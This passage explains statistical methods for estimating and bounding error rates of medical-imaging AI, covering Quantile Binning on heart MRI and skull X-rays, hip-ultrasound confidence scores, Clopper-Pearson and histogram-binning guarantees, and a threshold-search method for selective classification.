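Schöbs and colleagues tested the method on two sets of heart MRI scans and one set of skull X-rays. The heart scans were 303 short-axis images, which show the heart in cross-section, and 422 four-chamber images, which vary more and are harder. A radiologist had marked three landmarks on each heart image. The skull X-rays had 19 landmarks each.

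The researchers split each heart dataset into eight parts, trained on six, calibrated on one and tested on the last, then rotated the parts until every image had been in a test set. They used five networks per ensemble and five bins. They reported calibration sets of about 30 heart images or 60 skull X-rays, although an eighth of a heart dataset would be 38 or 53 images. Either way, each bin's thresholds and bounds were estimated from roughly six to twelve images.

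The lowest-uncertainty bin had a smaller average error than the full set in every comparison. The table gives the mean error in millimetres, first for all cases and then for the lowest bin:

| Score | Four-chamber, U-Net | Four-chamber, PHD-Net | Short-axis, U-Net | Short-axis, PHD-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MHA | 10.00 → 6.79 | 11.07 → 5.80 | 5.86 → 3.62 | 3.58 → 2.78 |
| E-MHA | 6.36 → 4.93 | 9.14 → 4.70 | 4.37 → 2.98 | 3.36 → 2.39 |
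| E-CPV | 8.13 → 5.34 | 9.42 → 5.10 | 4.97 → 3.75 | 3.22 → 2.47 |

On average, the error fell by 35% with S-MHA, 33% with E-MHA and 32% with E-CPV, so the three scores were about equally good at identifying a fifth of predictions with lower error. E-MHA had the lowest errors in that fifth mainly because averaging the heatmaps gave better predictions overall. The reduction was larger where the network was less accurate. On four-chamber images, PHD-Net made larger errors than U-Net overall, and its error fell by 47% on average, compared with 30% for U-Net.

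These are averages over a bin, and some large errors remained. With S-MHA and PHD-Net on four-chamber images, the lowest-uncertainty bin had a mean error of 5.80 mm and a standard deviation of 9.03 mm. Distances cannot be negative, so a standard deviation that far above the mean suggests a few very large errors in that bin.

The rank correlation between score and error ranged from 0.27 to 0.53, where 1 means both rank cases in the same order and 0 means they have no consistent relation. E-CPV had the highest values on the four-chamber images (0.42 with U-Net and 0.53 with PHD-Net) but fell to 0.27 and 0.36 on the short-axis images. E-MHA stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 throughout.

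To test the bins themselves, the researchers compared the highest-uncertainty bin with the 20% of test cases that had the largest actual errors. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of cases in both groups divided by the number in at least one. On the skull X-rays, the index was 22% for E-MHA and 34% for E-CPV. On four-chamber images with U-Net, it was 22% for E-MHA and 32% for E-CPV.

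These percentages are easier to judge as counts. Among 100 cases, two random groups of 20 share 4 cases on average and together contain 36 different cases, so chance gives an index of 4/36, or 11%. An index of 22% means the two groups share about 7 cases, and 34% means about 10. Reviewing the highest bin would therefore catch 7 to 10 of the 20 worst predictions and miss the other 10 to 13. The review would still be worthwhile, since this bin held more of the largest errors than any other. The lowest bin matched the true best fifth less well, with an index of 14% to 19% in the same tests, or 5 to 6 shared cases out of 20, compared with 4 by chance.

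### Why so many errors fall outside the bounds

Schöbs and colleagues also counted how many test errors fell within the estimated bounds for their bin. For PHD-Net with S-MHA, the share in the lowest-uncertainty bin was 30% on four-chamber images and 27% on short-axis images. About seven in ten of the predictions that a hospital would be most inclined to accept had errors above the upper bound. The researchers attribute this to PHD-Net's peak heights, which are vote counts with no upper limit and so vary widely even among good predictions. With E-MHA the share rose to 62%, which still leaves more than a third of errors above the bound.

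The highest bin has only a lower bound. With S-MHA, 56% of the errors in that bin were above the bound, and with PHD-Net, 72% were. On skull X-rays, the shares were about 50% for E-MHA and 60% for E-CPV. Schöbs and colleagues treat the two skull X-ray figures as the accuracy of an upper bound on error for the predictions that remain after review. But those figures cover only the errors in the bin referred for review, and a hospital would need to know how many of the errors in the accepted predictions are below the bound.

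Many errors exceed their bin's estimated upper bound, partly because the calibration set is small but mainly because least squares estimates averages. When the regression pools several cases, it fits them with their mean error, since the mean minimizes the total squared distance. The fitted line therefore approximates the average error at each score, and a bin's "upper bound" is the average error of cases at its upper edge. Individual errors scatter around that average, and more calibration data would make the line more accurate without reducing the scatter.

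A simple model shows how often the bound would fail even with unlimited data. Suppose the horizontal and vertical errors of a landmark are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero. If the average distance from the true point is *m*, then

P(error ≤ *t*) = 1 − exp(−π*t*² / 4*m*²).

Setting *t* = *m* gives 54%, so 46% of the cases at the edge of a bin would have errors above its upper bound even if the line were exactly right. Cases further inside the bin have a lower average error and exceed the bound less often. Real landmark errors also include a few very large ones, which raise the average, so more of the ordinary errors fall below it. The measured 62% is about what one would expect from a well-fitted average.

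The same model explains why bins with two bounds do even worse. If the average error in a middle bin rises from 5 mm at its lower edge to 6 mm at its upper edge, a case in the middle has an average error of 5.5 mm, but only a 13% chance that its actual error lies between 5 and 6 mm.

A clinician can reasonably read "4 mm" as the average error expected at the edge of the bin, but not as a limit on the error for an individual patient. Guaranteed bounds on error size require a different method, such as the one in *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025).

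### The middle bins

In the experiments, the middle bins matched the true error groups less well than the outer ones, and their bounds contained significantly fewer errors. Schöbs (2023), in *Anatomical Landmark Localisation and Uncertainty Estimation*, a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, gives the mean error in all five bins. Three of the twelve combinations, in millimetres, are:

| Images, network and score | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
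|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chamber, PHD-Net, E-CPV | 5.10 | 5.38 | 5.87 | 9.66 | 25.04 |
| Four-chamber, U-Net, S-MHA | 6.79 | 9.74 | 7.52 | 8.66 | 18.09 |
| Short-axis, U-Net, E-MHA | 2.98 | 3.32 | 3.11 | 4.29 | 8.56 |

Mean error changes most between bins 4 and 5 in every row. In the first row, bins 1 to 3 hardly differ, so a hospital could accept all three instead of bin 1 alone. That would increase its coverage from about 20% to 60% and raise the mean error only from 5.1 to about 5.5 mm. In the second row, bin 2 has a higher mean error than bins 3 and 4, so a hospital that accepted bin 2 and reviewed bin 3 would be reviewing the predictions that are more accurate on average.

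The estimated bounds would not reveal this, because isotonic regression prevents the fitted error from falling as the score rises, even if the score does not predict error. Checking whether the bins' actual errors follow the same order requires separate test cases.

The regression can also make a middle bin's bounds meaninglessly tight. If case 7 in the worked example had an error of 4 mm instead of 10 mm, the fit would pool cases 5, 6 and 7 at 5.3 mm. Both edges of bin 3 would then have the same fitted value, so its lower and upper bounds would both be 5.3 mm.

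### How many bins to use

A hospital that reviews only the highest-uncertainty bin reviews half of its cases if there are two bins and a tenth if there are ten. Schöbs and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 bins on the skull X-rays. The mean error in the highest bin rose with the number of bins, because a narrower top bin contains only the more extreme cases.

They also conclude that fewer bins sort the cases more accurately, because with E-CPV the Jaccard index for the highest bin was 50% with two bins and 25% with ten. Part of this drop is arithmetic. Two randomly chosen groups that each contain 1/*Q* of the cases have an expected index of about 1/(2*Q* − 1), which is 33% for two bins and 5% for ten. In terms of shared cases, the highest of two bins contained about 67% of the worst half, where chance gives 50%, and the highest of ten contained about 40% of the worst tenth, where chance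 gives 10%. The highest of ten bins was therefore more selective relative to chance, even though it missed a larger share of the cases it was meant to catch.

The size of the calibration set limits how many bins can be used. Dividing 30 calibration images into ten bins leaves three images per bin, and results on the heart scans were poor with ten bins or more. The researchers warn against using more than ten bins with fewer than 60 calibration cases.

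In the thesis, Schöbs tried to get around the weak middle bins by making 20 bins and merging all but the first and last. About 87% of the skull landmarks fell into the merged bin and 6% or 7% into each outer bin. More errors fell inside the bounds than with 20 separate bins, simply because the merged bin's bounds were so far apart. Compared with three equal bins, the lowest bin had a smaller mean error and the highest picked out extreme errors better. But a hospital would have to accept or review 87% of its cases together.

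### Ambiguous landmarks

Some landmarks have no exact position. On a smooth curve of bone, for instance, experts may agree on how far the point lies from the edge but not on where it lies along the edge. To see how this ambiguity affects the bins, Schöbs and colleagues used five skull landmarks that 11 people had marked on 100 of the images. The spread of the marks shows how ambiguous each landmark is and in which direction.

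Predictions were worse for the more ambiguous landmarks, but E-MHA and E-CPV still put most of the gross errors into the highest bin. The direction of the ambiguity mattered more for E-MHA than for E-CPV. On the two landmarks whose marks were stretched in one direction, the Jaccard index for E-MHA's highest bin was 16% and 20%, compared with 23%, 24% and 40% on the other three. The index for E-CPV was at least 28% on all five.

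The likely reason is that U-Net is trained to draw round blobs, so its heatmap cannot easily represent uncertainty that runs along a line. Five networks can represent it by each predicting a different point along the line, and E-CPV measures the distance between those points. Schöbs and colleagues recommend E-CPV for landmarks with this kind of ambiguity and E-MHA for others. If nobody has measured the ambiguity, they suggest checking whether errors are nearly the same in every E-MHA bin, which can be a sign of it. When computing power allows only one network, S-MHA is an option, and they found it surprisingly good at identifying the best and worst fifths of predictions.

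### Later uses and a Gaussian-process alternative

Quantile Binning can be useful without its error bounds. Schöbs describes a system that predicts from heart MRI whether a patient has high pulmonary arterial wedge pressure, a measurement that helps doctors assess the left side of the heart. The system uses landmarks to align the scans, so a misplaced landmark can spoil a training example. The developers divided the landmark predictions into 50 bins and removed the 129 of 1,081 patients who had a landmark in one of the five most uncertain bins. The AUROC for telling high from low pressure rose from 0.804 to 0.833 on larger images and from 0.789 to 0.815 on smaller ones. These gains are no larger than the standard deviation between parts of the test set, which was 0.03 to 0.06.

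The thesis also tries to replace heatmap scores with a more principled estimate from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a probability distribution for each prediction. Here the distribution consists of an average position and a covariance matrix that describes the spread around it. Gaussian processes are slow on large images, so a U-Net first finds the approximate position, and the Gaussian process then analyses a 64 by 64 pixel square around it.

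On three skull landmarks, the Gaussian process had a mean error of 1.81 mm, compared with 1.15 mm for the better of two neural networks. Schöbs judged the uncertainty by the negative log predictive density, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability density to the true position. The Gaussian process scored 5.54 and the better network 5.51. Schöbs considers the near tie encouraging because the Gaussian process's larger errors worsen its score. The other network differed only in the width of the heatmap blobs it was trained to produce, yet it scored 6.83, so the spread of a heatmap depends heavily on a setting the developer chooses.

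A more serious problem for sorting patients was that the Gaussian process reported nearly the same uncertainty for every prediction of a given landmark. Such a score is useless for sorting, like the constant 92% confidence in the X-ray example. The model's covariance is the sum of a part that depends on the image and a noise term that is the same for every image, and the noise term came to dominate during training. Schöbs suggests letting the noise term vary with the image. The Gaussian process also took weeks to tune, while the neural network trained in less than an hour.

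### Confidence about a clinical cut-off

Doctors often calculate a measurement from landmarks and compare it with a cut-off. An error of a few millimetres may change one patient's diagnosis but not another's. *From landmark uncertainty to clinical confidence* (Clement, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in ultrasound screening for developmental dysplasia of the hip, in which the ball of an infant's hip joint does not sit properly in its socket. A removable harness usually corrects the condition if doctors find it early, but a missed case may need surgery.

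Doctors assess the hip with two measurements. The Graf α angle, between two lines along the bone, counts as healthy at 60° or more. Femoral head coverage, the share of the ball that lies within the socket, counts as healthy above 50%. An error of 3° would not change the result for a hip measured at 75° but could for one measured at 61°.

The researchers trained a network on scans from Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool, which supplied 1,107 scans of 885 infants for training and testing. The network produces a heatmap for each of seven landmarks. The software then draws one random point from each heatmap, with likelier points drawn more often, and calculates the angle and the coverage from them. It does this 10,000 times. The confidence that the hip is healthy is the share of results on the healthy side of the cut-off. For the angle,

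confidence = (number of draws with α ≥ 60°) / 10,000.

If 7,300 draws give an angle of at least 60°, the confidence is 73%. A confidence of 2% means that, according to the model, the hip is almost certainly unhealthy, so the uncertain scans are those near 50%. *Confidence in Angle Predictions for Clinical Decision Support*, an earlier study by Clement, Willoughby and Voiculescu, applied the idea to the angle alone.

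To see whether clinicians were unsure about the same hips as the model, the researchers asked five senior and five junior clinicians to mark the landmarks on 70 scans. They combined the ten sets of marks into one heatmap per landmark and calculated confidence from it in the same way as for the model. The correlation between the model's confidence and the clinicians' was 0.928 for the angle and 0.966 for coverage.

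These figures probably overstate the agreement on difficult cases. Clement and colleagues note that the values form clusters. If most hips are clearly healthy or clearly unhealthy, the correlation can be high even when the model and the clinicians disagree about the few in between, which are the ones that need review. The model and the clinicians agreed much less on the spread of the measurements, with correlations of 0.389 for the angle and 0.589 for coverage, so the model's degree of uncertainty often differed from the clinicians'.

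Some of the 70 scans may also have been in the training data. The paper describes them as 6% of the test set, but they are 6% of the whole collection. The model's mean angle error was 1.59° on these scans and 4.7° on the full test set. The researchers attribute the difference partly to averaging over many draws, but testing on scans used in training could also lower the error. They also acknowledge that, because they split the data by scan, one hip of an infant could be in the training set and the other in the test set.

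The study does not provide an error bound. The researchers compare the model's confidence with that of clinicians but do not test its calibration. The confidence also reflects only uncertainty about where the landmarks lie, not other problems such as a poor image.

The researchers then applied the network to 50 scans from each of two other English hospitals, where it was less accurate on most measures:

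| | Alder Hey test set | Milton Keynes University Hospital | Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the angle | 4.7° | 10.7° | 5.8° |
| Accuracy using the angle | 93.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Unhealthy hips found using the angle | 88.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Mean error of coverage (percentage points) | 1.25 | 12.46 | 3.23 |
| Accuracy using coverage | 95.1% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
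| Unhealthy hips found using coverage | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |

Different scanners may explain part of the decline, and both sites were referral hospitals, whose patients may differ from those in routine screening. Using the angle, the network missed about three in ten unhealthy hips at each hospital. Sorting by confidence would have sent those hips to a clinician if the network's confidence was close to 50%, but the infants would have gone home without treatment if it was close to 100%. Clement and colleagues report confidence only for the 70 scans from Alder Hey, so we can't tell which would have happened.

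## Bounding the error rate in a fixed bin

Quantile Binning only estimates its bounds, and many errors exceed them. For labels, or for measurements judged right or wrong against a tolerance, a developer can get a guaranteed bound by counting errors. Suppose the developer sets a bin's thresholds before looking at the calibration set, *m* calibration cases then fall in the bin, and the model gets *k* of them wrong. The observed error rate is *k*/*m*, but the true error rate, over an unlimited number of similar cases, may be higher.

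### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The standard upper limit on the true rate comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives it by treating each case as the toss of a biased coin. Let *p* be the true error rate. If the cases are independent draws from one population, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors is

*F*(*k*; *m*, *p*) = Σ C(*m*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*.

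Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *m*. The higher the true rate, the smaller the chance of so few errors. Suppose a bin has 2 errors in 200 cases. With a true rate of 1%, a result this good or better would occur 68% of the time. With a true rate of 2% it would occur 24% of the time, with 3.1% about 5% of the time, and with 4% only about 1% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound rules out every rate that makes the result too unlikely and keeps the highest one left:

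*U* = the largest *p* for which *F*(*k*; *m*, *p*) ≥ δ.

With δ = 5%, the bound for 2 errors in 200 cases is about 3.1%, three times the observed rate.

The bound is too low only if *F*(*k*; *m*, *p*) < δ at the true rate *p*. The observed count is then among the lowest possible counts, whose combined probability at that rate is below δ. So the bound holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, whatever the true rate is. The argument works for any *m*, so the guarantee still holds when the number of cases in the bin varies between calibration sets.

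Statistics software computes *U* as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *m* − *k*. With no errors, the formula is short enough for a pocket calculator. The chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δ gives

*U* = 1 − δ^(1/*m*).

If a bin has no errors in 6 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 39%. The bound falls to 4.9% with no errors in 60 cases and 1.0% with none in 299. The smallest bins in the heart experiments with Quantile Binning held only six landmarks, so even if all six were within tolerance, the true share outside tolerance could be more than a third.

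*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the rule of three, a shortcut that drug safety researchers use. If none of the *n* participants in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. The 3 is ln(1/0.05), or 2.996, rounded. For *n* = 60 the rule gives 5%, close to the exact 4.9%, but for *n* = 6 it gives 50%, well above the exact 39%.

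A common alternative is to take the observed error rate plus or minus two standard errors. Langford warns against it because the interval has zero width when there are no errors, so six correct outputs would put the bin's error rate at exactly zero. The method therefore fails on bins with few errors, which are the ones a hospital most wants to accept.

The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of failure at each end. For no errors in 60 cases, it is 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for a one-sided 95% bound, so it helps to check which kind a published result reports.

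The bound also applies to negative labels alone. In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, 14 of the 443 no-biopsy suggestions were wrong, which gives a bound of about 4.9% if the images are independent.

### How many cases a low bound requires

The number of cases needed rises in inverse proportion to the target. The table shows how many calibration cases a bin must contain for its bound to be at or below the target with 95% confidence:

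| Target error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A target of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases with no errors. These counts are for one bin. If a bin receives a fifth of all cases, a developer needs about 1,500 labelled cases to put 299 in it, and experts have to check all 1,500.

The smallest sample that can meet the target is often a poor choice, because a good bin may still fail. If the true error rate is 0.5% and the target is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 cases is only 22%, so the hospital would usually reject a bin whose error rate is half the target. To have about an 80% chance of success, it would need roughly 1,940 cases in the bin, with up to 12 errors allowed. The hospital has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the bound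 falls below the target, it gets many chances to succeed by luck, and the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

More cases also bring the bound closer to the observed error rate, though slowly. If exactly 1% of the predictions in a bin are wrong, the bound is 4.7% with 100 cases, 1.7% with 1,000 and 1.2% with 10,000.

### Several bins at once

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With five bins, the chance that at least one of the five bounds is too low can be as high as 25%. If the bounds fail independently and each has exactly a 5% chance of failing, it is about 23%. A hospital that wants all five bounds to hold with 95% probability can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ (here 5%) by the number of bins, so each bin gets a 99% bound. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most five times 1%, or 5%, because the chance that any of several events happens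 is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

| Errors / cases in the bin | One bin | Five bins, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 6 | 39% | 54% |
| 0 / 60 | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 2 / 200 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 6 / 600 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 0 / 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

A developer would need 459 cases instead of 299 to restore the 1% bound in a bin without errors. The increase is fairly small because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

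The five shares of δ need not be equal, as long as the developer fixes them beforehand. If the hospital cares mostly about the lowest-uncertainty bin, it could assign 4% to that bin and 0.25% to each of the other four. If the lowest bin then had no errors in 60 cases, the bound on its error rate would be 5.2%. The hospital needs no correction if it decides in advance to accept only that bin and makes no claim about the rest, but it does need one if it looks at all five results and accepts whichever bins did well.

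Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give another formula that covers all the bins at once. With *B* bins and *N* cases in a given bin, its true rate lies within

√(2*V* ln(3*B*/α) / *N*) + 3 ln(3*B*/α) / *N*

of its observed rate, simultaneously for every bin, with probability at least 1 − α. *V* is the variance of the right-or-wrong results in the bin. The formula is convenient for proofs but loose for small bins. With five bins and no errors in 60 cases, *V* is zero and the second term alone gives 28.5%, compared with 7.4% from the corrected Clopper-Pearson bound.

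Gupta and colleagues prove in the same paper that if the score can take any value in a range, no method can provide useful intervals for the error rate at each exact score without assumptions about the data. For some distributions, the average width of these intervals must be at least 0.5 − α however many calibration cases there are, which is 45 percentage points when α is 5%. The calibration set will almost never contain two patients with exactly the same score, and the error rate could change sharply between neighbouring scores such as 0.137 and 0.138. Temperature scaling and similar recalibration methods leave as many distinct scores as before, so they cannot guarantee useful intervals either. Binning avoids the problem by replacing the rate at each score with an average over many scores.

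### Thresholds cut from the same cases

The calculations so far require thresholds that do not depend on the cases used to count errors. The worst violation is to place a threshold after seeing where the errors are. Suppose an uncertainty score is worthless, so that 5% of outputs are wrong at every score. A developer sorts 960 calibration cases by score, cuts them into 16 groups of 60, and looks for a group without errors. Any one group has a 4.6% chance of having none, but the chance that at least one of the 16 has none is 53%. The developer could then announce a bound of 4.9% for that group, although its true error rate is 5%. The announced bound would be too low more than half the time instead of 5% of the time. A developer who could move the thresholds freely would find an error-free group even more often. Methods that search for a threshold to meet an error target have to correct for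 this.

Equal-count bins, as in Quantile Binning, use the scores of particular calibration cases as thresholds, so a different calibration set would have produced different thresholds. The developer places them without looking at the errors, but the cases in a bin still helped to define it, so they may not behave like independent draws from it.

One remedy is to split the calibration set at random, using one half to place the thresholds and the other to count errors. The Clopper-Pearson bound is then valid for each bin, but with 1,000 cases and five bins, each bin has about 100 cases for counting errors instead of 200. One error in 100 gives a corrected bound of 6.5%, compared with 4.1% for two errors in 200.

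### The guarantee for equal-count bins

Gupta and Ramdas (2021) proved in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* that splitting the calibration set is unnecessary. Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, divides the calibration cases into bins of equal count and uses the observed rate in each bin as its estimated probability. The method was already popular and worked well in experiments, but earlier guarantees for calibration sets of limited size required splitting the set.

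The proof depends on a property of sorted random samples. Suppose we sort a random sample of 1,001 cases with different scores and split it at the middle case, which has a score of 0.30. We then know that 500 of the other cases have lower scores, but nothing more about those 500. They behave exactly like 500 independent draws from all cases with scores below 0.30. The same is true of the 500 cases above the threshold. Only the middle case has to be left out, because its score is the threshold.

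With several thresholds, the argument applies to each bin separately. Once the thresholds are known, the results in a bin are independent, and each has the same chance of being an error. Gupta and Ramdas apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expected value, and divide the failure probability among the bins as in the Bonferroni correction.

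Their theorem concerns the probability of a positive label, but it also covers error rates if "positive" means that the AI output is wrong. Let *n* be the number of calibration cases and *B* the number of bins, with *n* ≥ 2*B*. If the scores have a continuous distribution, then with probability at least 1 − α the observed and true rates differ by at most

ε = √[ln(2*B*/α) / (2(⌊*n*/*B*⌋ − 1))]

in every bin at once. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the −1 accounts for the case lost at a cut. If the developer keeps the cases at the cuts in the counts, as Zadrozny and Elkan did, the limit grows by 1/⌊*n*/*B*⌋.

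For 1,000 cases in five bins with α = 5%, ⌊*n*/*B*⌋ − 1 is 199 and ln(200) is 5.30, so

ε = √(5.30 / 398) = 0.115.

Each bin's true error rate is therefore within 11.5 percentage points of its observed rate. For a bin with 2 errors in 199 cases, the theorem gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the true rate, while the Clopper-Pearson bound with the five-bin correction is 4.2%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is also valid here because the first part of the proof shows that the errors in each bin follow the binomial distribution it assumes. A hospital can therefore use equal-count bins, leave out the cases at the cuts and apply the tighter bound.

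A small part of the difference comes from the theorem limiting deviations in both directions, but a one-sided version would still have a margin of 10.8 points. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality giving the same margin for every observed rate. That margin has to be wide enough for a true rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest, and the count varies much less when errors are rare. With 100 errors in 200 cases, the corrected Clopper-Pearson margin would be about 8 points, much closer to Hoeffding's.

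This may be why Gupta and Ramdas saw no benefit from Clopper-Pearson. They used credit card default data, and with 1,000 calibration cases the two methods gave nearly identical results. Defaults were probably much more common in most of their bins than errors would be in a bin that a hospital wants to accept.

Avoiding the split did help in the same experiments. With 1,000 calibration cases and ten bins, the estimated default rate was within 5 points of the observed rate for about 79% of test cases without a split and 63% with one. The difference in what they could prove was larger. To guarantee that a new case lands in a bin whose estimate is within 10 points of the truth, with 90% probability, they needed 1,500 cases without a split. The earlier theory for split samples required about 17,500, and even that figure assumed a better constant than anyone had proved. (A developer who has already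 split the data can ignore the 17,500 and apply Clopper-Pearson to the number of cases that actually landed in each bin.)

In the experiments, isotonic regression, the fitting method in Quantile Binning, did well on average over all test cases but badly when every group had to be accurate at once. It tends to produce groups of very different sizes, and its estimates for the small ones were poor.

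Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which keep ε below about 12, 8 and 6 percentage points at α = 10%. Even a margin of 6 points is too wide for a hospital that wants to limit errors to 1% or 2%. With the Clopper-Pearson bound, it is better to choose the number of bins based on how many cases each accepted bin needs.

The theorem requires continuous scores, which rules out ties. A language model that states its confidence from 1 to 10 gives hundreds of cases the same score, and an equal-count threshold may split them. Gupta and Ramdas add a tiny random number to each score to break ties. The guarantee then holds, but two patients with the same stated confidence may end up in different bins, one for review and one not. It seems simpler to fix the bins in advance, for example at 1 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 10, and accept that they will hold different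 numbers of cases.

### How intervals perform on medical images

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how often common confidence intervals contain the true value, which a 95% interval should do about 95% of the time. They used results from 12 classification tasks and 12 tasks in which software outlines structures in images, with 19 models for each type of task. For each of the 456 combinations of task and model, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew up to 10,000 artificial samples of various sizes from it, computed an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

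For accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, Clopper-Pearson 95% intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time. This is expected, because errors come in whole numbers and the method makes intervals too wide rather than too narrow. The Wilson interval, which is based on a normal approximation, came closest to 95% in very small samples. With 10 cases, its median coverage (how often the interval contained the true accuracy) was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, which recomputes accuracy on many random resamples of the data. The interval based on two standard errors did poorly, as Langford had warned.

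Researchers might reasonably prefer the Wilson bound for describing a model's accuracy, but it cannot replace the Clopper-Pearson bound as a guarantee. For no errors in 60 cases, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 4.3%. If the true error rate is 4.5%, a sample of 60 contains no errors 6.3% of the time, and each time the Wilson bound is too low. It therefore fails more often than the 5% allowed, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound for the same samples is 4.9%, which is above the true rate.

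Hoeffding's inequality also gives a guarantee, but for the average overlap between outlines its intervals were typically more than three times as wide as those from the standard methods. André and colleagues attribute this to how little the guarantee assumes about the data. For right-or-wrong results, Clopper-Pearson avoids most of the extra width because it uses the exact distribution of the count.

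They also found that an interval 10 points wide typically required about 250 cases for classification but only 50 for outlining. They suggest this is because a label gives only one right-or-wrong result per patient, while an outline is scored on thousands of pixels. A developer who uses a tolerance to convert overlap scores to right or wrong discards that extra information, and so needs about as many cases as for labels.

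The study drew its samples from whole test sets rather than bins, and an accepted bin should have a lower error rate than the set it came from. The bootstrap intervals for accuracy that failed badly with 50 cases all came from datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others. A bin with one error per hundred cases is unbalanced in a similar way, so the bootstrap may do worse there than the study's typical figures suggest. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee does not depend on how rare the errors are.

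### Several scans from one patient

All these methods assume independent cases. If a patient has unusual anatomy or a metal implant, the model may make the same mistake on every scan, so five scans of that patient provide little more information than one. André and colleagues left repeated images of one patient for a separate study.

A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

*m* / (1 + (*c* − 1)ρ),

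where *m* is the number of scans, *c* the number per patient, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same patient. Suppose a bin contains 300 scans, five from each of 60 patients, and no errors. Treating the scans as independent gives a bound of 1.0%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is 100 scans and the bound is 3.0%. If the model is always right or always wrong on all five scans of a patient, the effective sample is 60 and the bound is 4.9%. A bin without errors provides no information about ρ, so the developer would have to estimate it from other data.

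*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a review of AI for finding tooth decay, found that many reports counted several teeth or images from one person as independent, which can make results look more precise than they are. Researchers cannot correct for this later if the dataset does not record which images came from the same patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* reports intervals for individual images because its data lacked this information.

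When the data show which patient each image came from, researchers can resample whole patients instead of single images. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* did this 5,000 times. One radiologist missed 8.4% of 438 findings on dental X-rays, with an interval of 5.9% to 11.2%. Treating the findings as independent would have given about 5.8% to 11.0%, so resampling by patient barely changed the interval. Different findings in one patient may be less closely related than repeated scans of the same organ.

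Resampling patients does not work for a bin without errors, because every resample also has no errors and the upper limit is always zero. A safer method is to pick one scan at random from each patient in the bin and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to those scans. In the example above, this gives an upper limit of 4.9% from 60 scans without any assumption about ρ. The bound applies to an error rate in which every patient counts equally, however many scans each one had.

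## Choosing thresholds to meet an error target

The Clopper-Pearson bound gives a limit on the error rate of a given bin. A hospital usually starts instead with the error rate it can tolerate among accepted cases, and needs a threshold that meets this target while referring as few cases as possible. A developer could compute the bound at many thresholds and pick the most permissive one that meets the target, but the method has to correct for this search because each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck.

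### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* finds the threshold by binary search. The user supplies a target error rate *r\**, a failure probability δ and *m* calibration cases.

1. Sort the cases by uncertainty score and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound, using δ/⌈log₂ *m*⌉ instead of δ. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
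3. If the bound is below *r\**, try a more permissive threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. After ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

Halving keeps the correction small. With 1,000 cases there are only ten tests, so for a total δ of 5% each test uses 0.5%. Here are the first five rounds for the invented X-rays, with a target of 3%:

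| Round | X-rays accepted | Errors | Bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 2.5% | More permissive |
| 2 | 750 | 15 | 3.7% | Stricter |
| 3 | 625 | 7 | 2.7% | More permissive |
| 4 | 687 | 9 | 2.9% | More permissive |
| 5 | 718 | 12 | 3.3% | Stricter |

The other five rounds end near 690 accepted X-rays, of which 1.3% are wrong. A developer who only wanted an observed error rate below 3% could have accepted about 840. The guarantee therefore requires about 150 extra readings per 1,000 X-rays. The last threshold tested may also have narrowly missed the target, so the developer has to check the returned bound.

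The proof treats each tested threshold as if it were fixed in advance, but the result of one round determines which threshold the next round tests. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached would correct this flaw but widen the bound.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on small everyday photographs, using about 5,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, with δ set to 0.1%. For a target error of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test photographs and misclassified 0.92% of those it accepted. The test error was below the reported bound for all six targets from 1% to 6%.

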